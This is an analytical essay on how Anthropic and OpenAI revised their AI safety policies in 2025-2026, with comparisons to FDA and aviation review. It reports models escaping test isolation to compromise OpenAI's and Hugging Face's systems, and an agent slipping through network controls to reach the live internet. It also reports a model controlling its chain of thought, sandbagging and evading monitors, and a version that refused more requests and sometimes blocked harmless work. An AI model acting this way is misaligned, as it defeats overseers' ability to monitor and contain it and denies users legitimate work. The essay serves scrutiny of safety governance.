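The second version also doubled the time allowed between full rounds of testing, from three months to six. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It had just missed the old deadline by three days. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits this lapse and others, including tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The change looks like a correction, even though it allowed less frequent testing, because a company trying to avoid its tests would probably not have published a list of its own failures. The same version also required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

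The next revision, on 31 March 2025, is harder to defend. Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels. In May it began using ASL-3 safeguards, so under the old promise the ASL-4 tests would arguably have had to be ready at about that time. The web log describes the revision as "minor updates" and mentions only the vaguer commitment that replaced the promise, to reconsider the thresholds whenever safeguards went up a level. Anthropic disclosed the deletion only in the change log inside the policy.

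A third revision followed on 14 May 2025, the month Anthropic activated ASL-3. The security part of that standard was meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff working for a foreign government. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights.

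Anthropic announced this change and explained it. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees were capable of the theft anyway. These are arguments about likelihood, and one thief who posted the weights online could also give large numbers of people an unprotected model. The revision lowered the requirements just as the standard took effect, so it shows two of the signs of erosion, but this does not prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard.

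### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Five days later it wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. A model reached this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model had reached it, the company would have had to produce an "affirmative case" identifying the main dangers of a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had dealt with them.

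Version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February, removed both the AI R&D-4 threshold and the requirement for an affirmative case. It set a higher threshold instead, at which AI doubles the speed of AI progress. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it maintained that the model was below AI R&D-4. But it had promised that report separately, when it launched the previous model.

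The larger change was to the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever others do, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

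Two kinds of publication partly replace the pause. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic lists safety goals that it calls public but not binding, and it reports openly on whether it meets them. Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks.

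The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains three commitments that depend on competitors. In the first two, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| It has the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
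| Its competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence of a significant improvement that costs no more to adopt | To try hard to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires a delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic expects. One careless competitor is enough to cancel the second promise. Anthropic also admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

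### The collective-action argument

A collective-action problem arises when everyone would be better off if all showed restraint, but anyone who shows restraint alone loses out. Anthropic's argument runs as follows:

1. The danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one careful company pauses and the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace.
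3. The company that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and its influence with them.
4. The world may therefore be less safe than if it had continued.
5. A company should not promise in advance to do something that could make the world less safe, so its promise to pause should depend on what others do.

On the highest safety levels, Anthropic also quotes a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to withstand the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. This is a good reason for Anthropic not to promise that level of security on its own, but a weaker one for withdrawing its promise of the level below, which it moved to its recommendations too.

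The step from the third point to the fourth is the least certain. Suppose five companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, for a total of about 4.9%. If one pauses, the total falls to about 3.9%. The pause would leave the world no safer only if losing that company's research and influence raised the risk from each of the other four to about 1.25%. That could happen, particularly if the others rely on its safety methods, but the policy contains no estimate of the effect. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

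A leading company's pause might also slow its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, a pause by the leader reduces the pressure on everyone. Any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can use the collective-action argument, and if they all use it, none of them will pause.

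Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0, partly because a pause would have been a credible warning that could have moved governments to act. They doubt that a Risk Report in which Anthropic admitted to unacceptable danger would get the same reaction. They also argue that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if the problem is collective action, and that it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

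They viewed the new policy more favourably after reading it more closely. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also saw a perverse incentive in the old rules, because the more Anthropic stood to lose by admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, the more reason it had to find that the model had not.

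The critic thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the revision broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, in effect replied in *responsible scaling policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. Both points are true. But Anthropic put the promise in the policy's opening lines and the exception in a footnote, and Karnofsky accepts that readers could easily think the commitment was binding. Amodei also writes that many recruits joined because of Anthropic's responsible practices, so the company benefited from its reputation for keeping such promises.

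### Were the old thresholds too vague?

Anthropic's second stated reason for the rewrite was that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

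Vagueness is a weakness in any rule that depends on thresholds, but it does not explain why Anthropic dropped the pause. The old policy already dealt with doubt by requiring Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. When Anthropic could not be sure of this for biological weapons in 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution and found the burden reasonable. At higher levels, the same precaution could have meant stopping work. Vagueness was a good reason to write clearer thresholds, but the decision to drop the pause depended on the collective-action argument.

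Anthropic's replacement threshold for AI research was not much clearer either, and the company redefined it twice in five months. In April 2026 it specified that AI had to double the rate of progress in AI abilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough. Progress compounds, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year on some measure of effective scale, doubling the rate means an 81-fold improvement in a year, equal to two years of normal progress.

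Anthropic redefined the threshold a second time in version 3.4, on 8 July 2026. Under the new definition, steady or slowing overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if AI was making that progress far faster than it would otherwise have been. The company explained that the threshold was meant to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps speeding up. That reason is coherent, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the new threshold among the policy changes it covered. But the change narrowed what counted as a crossing, and the August report assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after the change took effect.

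### The new policy in use

Not all the 2026 revisions weakened the policy. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 required the company to disclose when it had removed material from a public report. It also changed who was entitled to see the full text, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing. Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December.

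The Roadmap has produced at least one result on time. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people for finding such flaws. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, which was one of Williams and Freund's concerns about the new arrangement.

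Outside reviewers got somewhat further with the August Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), which the newsletter writer Zinner co-wrote with a bot, reports that Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

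Readers of the public report could not have checked this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic had offered more openness in place of a promise to pause, but the public received METR's independent conclusions without most of the key evidence for them.

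On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced, in a filing for its stock market launch, that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The 2025 policy would have required Anthropic to pause if it lacked the safeguards for such a threshold, but the company had removed that requirement less than nine months before this announcement. The new policy instead required it to pursue security research, monitor its own AI development closely and publish its findings.

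The filing also gives some support to the point about perverse incentives, because Anthropic admitted to crossing a threshold once doing so no longer threatened to stop its work. But the company also had another reason to be candid, since companies selling shares face legal penalties for misleading investors.

Twenty days later Anthropic announced a delay anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic might extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

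The six-week delay shows that Anthropic can slow down without a rule forcing it to and without waiting for its competitors. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which does not suggest that investors considered the delay ruinous, but is weak evidence about the cost of a longer pause. Amodei also proposed a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

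## OpenAI in 2026: warnings, a breach and two pauses

Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay in November 2026. By then OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models twice, each time after a model had reached external systems that were meant to be off limits. Months before the more serious incident, two employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests.

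### The warnings

The New York Times saw the employees' emails and reported on them in September, in an article that Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously because they were not authorised to discuss the matter, said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

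The headline's word "ignored" is slightly wrong, because the executives replied and gave a reason. That reason makes the emails unusually good evidence of pressure to release. Reporters saw the emails themselves, whereas the complaints about GPT-4o's launch date came mostly from recollections. But the reprint paraphrases the executives' reply and does not name the models or say when they were due.

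OpenAI has since confirmed a gap in its monitoring. On 18 August it wrote that it had concentrated on models its own staff were using and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code.

The two employees described a missing safeguard, and the executives could have checked within a day whether it was missing. By contrast, the testers who found the 2025 update to GPT-4o "slightly off" could not say what was wrong with it. Still, a warning that proved right is easy to find after a disaster, and executives at a large company probably receive many that come to nothing. Adding the safeguard would also have been expensive, since OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.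 But the reported reply was about the schedule, not the cost.

OpenAI also had a procedure for such complaints. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised that any employee could raise concerns about how it was applying the framework, and that it would investigate possible violations. It is unclear whether anyone treated the emails as a complaint under the framework.

### The breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards to see everything they could do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes in general terms how the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. The Times reported that they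 attacked other organisations too.

The breach therefore happened during a safety evaluation. Testers have good reason to weaken a model's safeguards, because a determined attacker will try to do the same, but this makes the model most dangerous while they are testing it. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, those products were better protected than the company's own test. Rushed tests usually cause trouble by missing a danger, but this one created a danger because it lacked protection.

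A later experiment suggests that the behaviour was not a one-off. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the breach and put them in a simulated environment with tempting targets. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests. At that rate, a tester watching three attempts would have had a more than 90% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. However, OpenAI designed the simulation after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

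Other companies had the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic then found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) names Meta as well. One company's release date is unlikely to be the only reason three companies made the same mistake. The whole industry seems to have underestimated what its models could do inside a test.

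OpenAI's safety staff may also have been in some disarray that month. The Financial Times reported that in July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What the framework required at Critical

The 2025 framework was still in force that summer. Under it, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

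At that point OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The safeguards must also sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach Critical, it must add safeguards, but the framework does not explicitly require a halt.

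The rule covers development because a model this capable could do damage before anyone outside the company used it. The framework warned that even a High model might bypass OpenAI's isolation and monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to deal with every other risk. Fifteen months later, the models in the Hugging Face incident got past the controls isolating them.

A weakness of the halt is that it lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, which, read literally, means until it has written them down. The 2025 framework also contained no Critical standard. OpenAI said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one, but it ended up working out the details while a dangerous model was already in development.

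### Astra from August to September

Astra, which OpenAI released as GPT-6 Astra, was the first test of this rule. The model was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra |
| 7 August | It publishes the warning and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security controls |
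| 18 August | It discloses a two-week training pause, says its largest planned run is still on hold, and promises to revise the framework |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | It releases Astra to selected organisations |

The first two entries are the best evidence that a capability threshold can change what a company does. Experts assessed the test results, and OpenAI told the public the day after reaching its conclusion. It isolated Astra more strictly, restricted its access to networks and tools, and began monitoring it wherever it acted as an agent. It did all this before Astra was known to have harmed anyone. However, the breach had happened only weeks earlier, and OpenAI might have acted more slowly without it.

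The exact dates of the two-week pause are less clear. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, puts it in July. OpenAI's announcement of 18 August gives no start date, and its post of 1 September places the pause after the Hugging Face incident. The pause may therefore have been over, or nearly over, when OpenAI announced it. It covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release, including some of Astra's training. Smaller-scale work then continued under tighter controls. The largest planned run, meant for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold longer.

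OpenAI never stopped all its work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases, but that "neither is stopping". Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. That claim was somewhat bold, because the company had just disclosed breaches of its own.

By September there was strong evidence that Astra was Critical. Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on the new test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during it. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that Astra could do such work "without a person guiding each step", according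 to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI therefore restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Everyone else got a version that refused more requests and sometimes blocked harmless work. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch came less than a month after the first warning, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

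### Did OpenAI keep to the halt rule?

OpenAI appears to have released Astra before amending or replacing the rule. The company promised a revision on 18 August, but in its posts of 1 and 3 September it still judged Astra under the existing framework. On 28 September it was still working on a way to codify its new training practices. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not. This was never a firm promise, but the framework gave no other indication of when anyone would write the missing standard.

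Whether OpenAI met the rule depends on how strictly one reads it. OpenAI could argue that the requirement to halt applied only once it had decided, on 1 September, that Astra was Critical. By then it had described its safeguards, applied them and judged them sufficient, so a halt was no longer required. During the previous three weeks, when Astra was a model that might be Critical, the framework required extra safeguards, which OpenAI had added.

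On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have halted development from 7 August until it had published a Critical standard. Instead, some Astra training and testing continued throughout, and OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it announced the Critical rating. It also built the safeguards and decided what would count as sufficient during the same few weeks, with a launch approaching.

The lenient reading fits the framework's wording better, so OpenAI probably did not break its rule. But on that reading, the rule required very little. A company unsure about a model can keep developing it until the doubt is resolved, and by then it may have finished the safeguards that make a halt unnecessary. The rule would be harder to avoid if it required a halt as soon as a company could not rule out Critical abilities. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards in 2025 on the same basis.

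Outsiders also have no separate standard for checking OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption of the model's checkpoints, monitoring of all its tool use, and a period of restricted staff use before wider access. An expert can judge whether these measures are sensible, but cannot say whether they meet a Critical standard that OpenAI never published.

However, OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical model, even though one of the main safeguards worked less well on it than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That safeguard uses monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test without getting caught, it succeeded, and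 it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

OpenAI replied that these failures occurred mostly when testers had instructed Astra to evade the monitors. Without such instructions, Astra seemed better behaved. It never pursued the tempting targets in the simulation based on the breach, and it triggered about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These results are a reasonable argument for releasing it, but good behaviour in tests cannot fully make up for weaker monitoring, because monitoring is most useful when a model's good behaviour turns out to be unreliable. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable everywhere.

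### The September pause

On 20 September an agent practising searches in a training run reached the live internet. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and used a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident. OpenAI's safety case, its structured argument that the run was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. OpenAI attributed the failure to its network controls.

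OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to look for other gaps. OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. But if Condon has the timing right, OpenAI decided on the wider pause only on 25 September, so most of the affected work stopped for about six days.

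Condon's report links the pause to a different set of incidents. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. The commission said the agents had accessed only public information. These disclosures probably added to the pressure on OpenAI, but the company said it paused because of the training run.

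The September incident also showed that OpenAI had resumed training, confident in its summer repairs, before it had found all the gaps. On 18 August it had said it was designing its network controls so that no single compromised part could give a model unauthorised access to the internet. Ten days later it restarted its large training run because the new requirements were in place. Within another month an agent had found a way out. The harm seems to have been slight, and the second failure led to a broader halt than the first.

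### Who decided to stop

Both pauses show that a leading developer can stop important work while its rivals carry on. OpenAI said that the summer's security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In a later post, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, it said that pausing training and evaluation had hurt its competitive position. The company still launched Astra at the start of September, so a pause of a few weeks evidently did not stop it from competing. That weakens the claim that no company can stop alone and remain competitive, at least for short periods.

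Neither pause shows that a reviewer could have forced OpenAI to stop. OpenAI's announcements describe the pauses as decisions by the company, which also set the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them. They do not mention the SAG or the board's safety committee ordering a halt, though those bodies may have pushed for one in private.

The pauses also applied mostly to training and testing, and OpenAI kept releasing products. According to the change log of Astra's system card, OpenAI added information on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. On 29 September, during the wider pause, it added a section on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. Treating products differently is arguably reasonable, because their models, unlike those in training, have been through a release review. But it means the September pause put much less pressure on revenue than its description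 suggests.

A cancelled launch would be closer to the purpose of a release review. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) links to a report of 29 September that OpenAI had cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns. The cancellation would be strong evidence in the company's favour if its reviewers had found the problem and been able to insist on cancelling.

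The change most likely to last is a rule about alerts from OpenAI's new monitoring system, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the procedure calls for them to pause the run immediately if they can't, though OpenAI's own wording is a little softer, saying teams are "expected to" pause it. Either way, the default is to pause when staff are in doubt, whereas a reviewer with doubts about a release can only advise OpenAI's leaders to wait.

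In the emails, two employees asked for better monitoring, and executives told them that the tests had to stay on schedule. OpenAI accepted weeks of delay and a large bill for computing power to provide that monitoring only after the breach. The employees had identified the weakness in time, but they had no way to make executives act on it.

### The staff who left

David Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. On 3 October he published an essay in *The Atlantic* called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks necessary. He criticised its reliance on iterative deployment and wanted protections closer to those in nuclear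 power and aviation, with more research before companies build stronger systems.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The two pauses support this, but they also fit Robinson's description, because each came after a safeguard had failed. The disagreement is about whether a company should learn that it needs to slow down from the failure of a safeguard. Robinson gave a general judgement, and the reported passages do not accuse OpenAI of skipping a particular review, but he was better placed than almost anyone to see how the reviews worked.

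Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on matters central to the events of that summer. Korbak was the technical contact for METR in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and had studied why Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. Balesni also took part in the investigation. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

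The three set out their side in a letter to the SAG, the board's Safety and Security Committee and another oversight body, the Mission Advisory Council. The letter is Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking a story to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. The rest of their account differs from person to person:

- **Korbak** had worked closely with outsiders on the breach investigation while OpenAI was still writing its policies for such work, and says he made every effort to follow them.
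- **Balesni** had discussed with other companies how to keep models easy to monitor. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- **Wang** had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked for the access to end, that the IT department failed to remove it, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.

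Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that OpenAI disputes the three former employees' claims and says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Huo also reports that the three believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. In their letter they are more cautious, complaining mainly that conduct the company considered normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next.

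The researchers accept that Korbak and Balesni dealt extensively with outsiders and that Wang opened a message she should not have seen, but they deny that any of this broke the rules at the time. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in protecting the details of a security breach, and an employee who is sincere about safety can still be careless with a document. Nobody outside the company can tell which account is closer to the truth without seeing its evidence and the policies then in force. Neither side has shown that the dismissals were connected to a dispute over a particular release.

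The dismissals could weaken later reviews even if OpenAI was right about all three. A reviewer who can only advise has little power except to speak frankly and, sometimes, to ask an outside expert for help. After three coworkers have lost their jobs over contacts with outsiders, a cautious employee may decide not to ask. Korbak and colleagues say this is already happening. They have an interest in saying so, and such fear is hard to measure, but the reaction is plausible.

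They asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, to avoid any development that makes models harder to monitor, and to reaffirm that staff may raise concerns openly. They also asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would be useful whichever account is right, since OpenAI could enforce them and staff would know what they were.

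## What deadlines did to safety review in medicine, aviation and spaceflight

OpenAI's executives told the employees who warned about the company's monitoring that the tests had to stay on schedule. Reviewers of drugs, aircraft and spacecraft have worked under similar pressure for decades, and their fields have better records of the results. Researchers can count how many drugs approved in the US just before a deadline later had problems. Official inquiries into four fatal aircraft and Space Shuttle accidents reconstructed who had doubts beforehand and what happened to those doubts.

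### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine may be sold in the United States. In 1992, after patients' groups and drug companies complained that reviews took too long, Congress arranged for companies to pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA would finish 90% of reviews by a deadline, which was six months for priority drugs and 12 months for the rest, cut to ten months after 1997. According to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), missing these targets could have cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for its staff.

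Deadlines affected when the FDA made its decisions. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated, for each month of review, the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its sixth-month level. For standard drugs, approvals peaked in month 12 when the deadline was 12 months and in month 10 once the deadline was 10 months, a shift that is hard to explain on medical grounds.

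There is more dispute about whether the hurry did any harm. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, in a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They counted how many drugs the makers later withdrew for safety reasons, and how many received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. The rate was 14% for the near-deadline drugs and 3% for the others.

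Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the FDA could not reproduce these numbers. Carpenter admitted missing "four or five" black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, approved between 1993 and 2005. The gap remained, but those percentages come to only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few mistakes could change the result substantially.

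The 2012 study used 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved near the deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. A group including Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, disagreed again, and both sides were defending earlier work. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables, and that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant" once they had corrected for both.

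Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. Healio's *Almost one-third of FDA-approved therapeutics had postmarket safety events* (2017) reports that near-deadline approvals had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05. This effect is in the same direction as Carpenter's but smaller, and it was measured on a broader set of problems.

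Deadline pressure may not be the cause, since difficult drugs take longer to review and so are more likely to be approved near the deadline. This is plausible, though Carpenter's comparison group also included drugs that had overrun the deadline, which were presumably even more difficult. It is also possible that more time would not have helped. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that most of the easily measured facts in an FDA review do not predict later safety problems, and suggested that reviewers might be unable to foresee them. On balance, the link between deadlines and later safety problems is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

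Deadlines can have this effect even without legal force. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.64% of approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, although no regulator they knew of was formally judged on its output for the calendar year. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported adverse effects than other drugs, though they did not appear more complicated. Cohen and colleagues estimated that the rushes caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. But they could not measure how many patients benefited from the drugs, so they did not conclude that the rushes did more harm than good.

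### Speed without a last-minute rush

A fast review can still be a good one. In Downing's sample, drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many later safety problems as the others, perhaps because easy cases go through quickly. The FDA's breakthrough programme saves time mainly before the final review, by having senior regulators advise companies during trials. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), a think tank's summary of an economic study, reports that the programme cut late-stage development times by 23% and that the drugs were as safe afterwards as comparable ones.

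Carpenter and colleagues suspect that deadlines weaken the final stage of a review, when reviewers should be settling the warnings on the label and the plan for managing risks. GPT-4o's testers raised the same problem in 2024, when they warned the SAG that it would have little time to study their results.

A more recent FDA voucher programme shortened the review itself, promising from June 2025 to decide within one or two months on drugs that served national priorities. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, said that such a short review "does not have scientific precedent", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Unnamed officials claimed that reviewers had heard they could skip critical steps, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. FDA scientists still delayed two of the reviews, one by two weeks and the other by more than a month, over concerns that included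 a patient's death, Reuters reported in January 2026 from internal documents. The agency has awarded no new vouchers since its commissioner left in May and has reportedly shelved the programme, though the health department says it is continuing (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*).

In the older programme, reviewers faced a more immediate penalty for missing a deadline than for approving an unsafe drug. A missed deadline is visible the next day, whereas the drugs in Downing's study that had safety problems developed them a median of 4.2 years after approval. A reviewer who worries about both will naturally worry more about the deadline.

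### Boeing employees who reviewed Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees, whom it authorises to act on its behalf. Boeing's authorised representatives, as they were called, were supposed to judge the aircraft as the FAA would, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* calls such delegation nearly universal in manufacturing. One sensible reason for it is that the people who know a design best usually work for the company that produced it.

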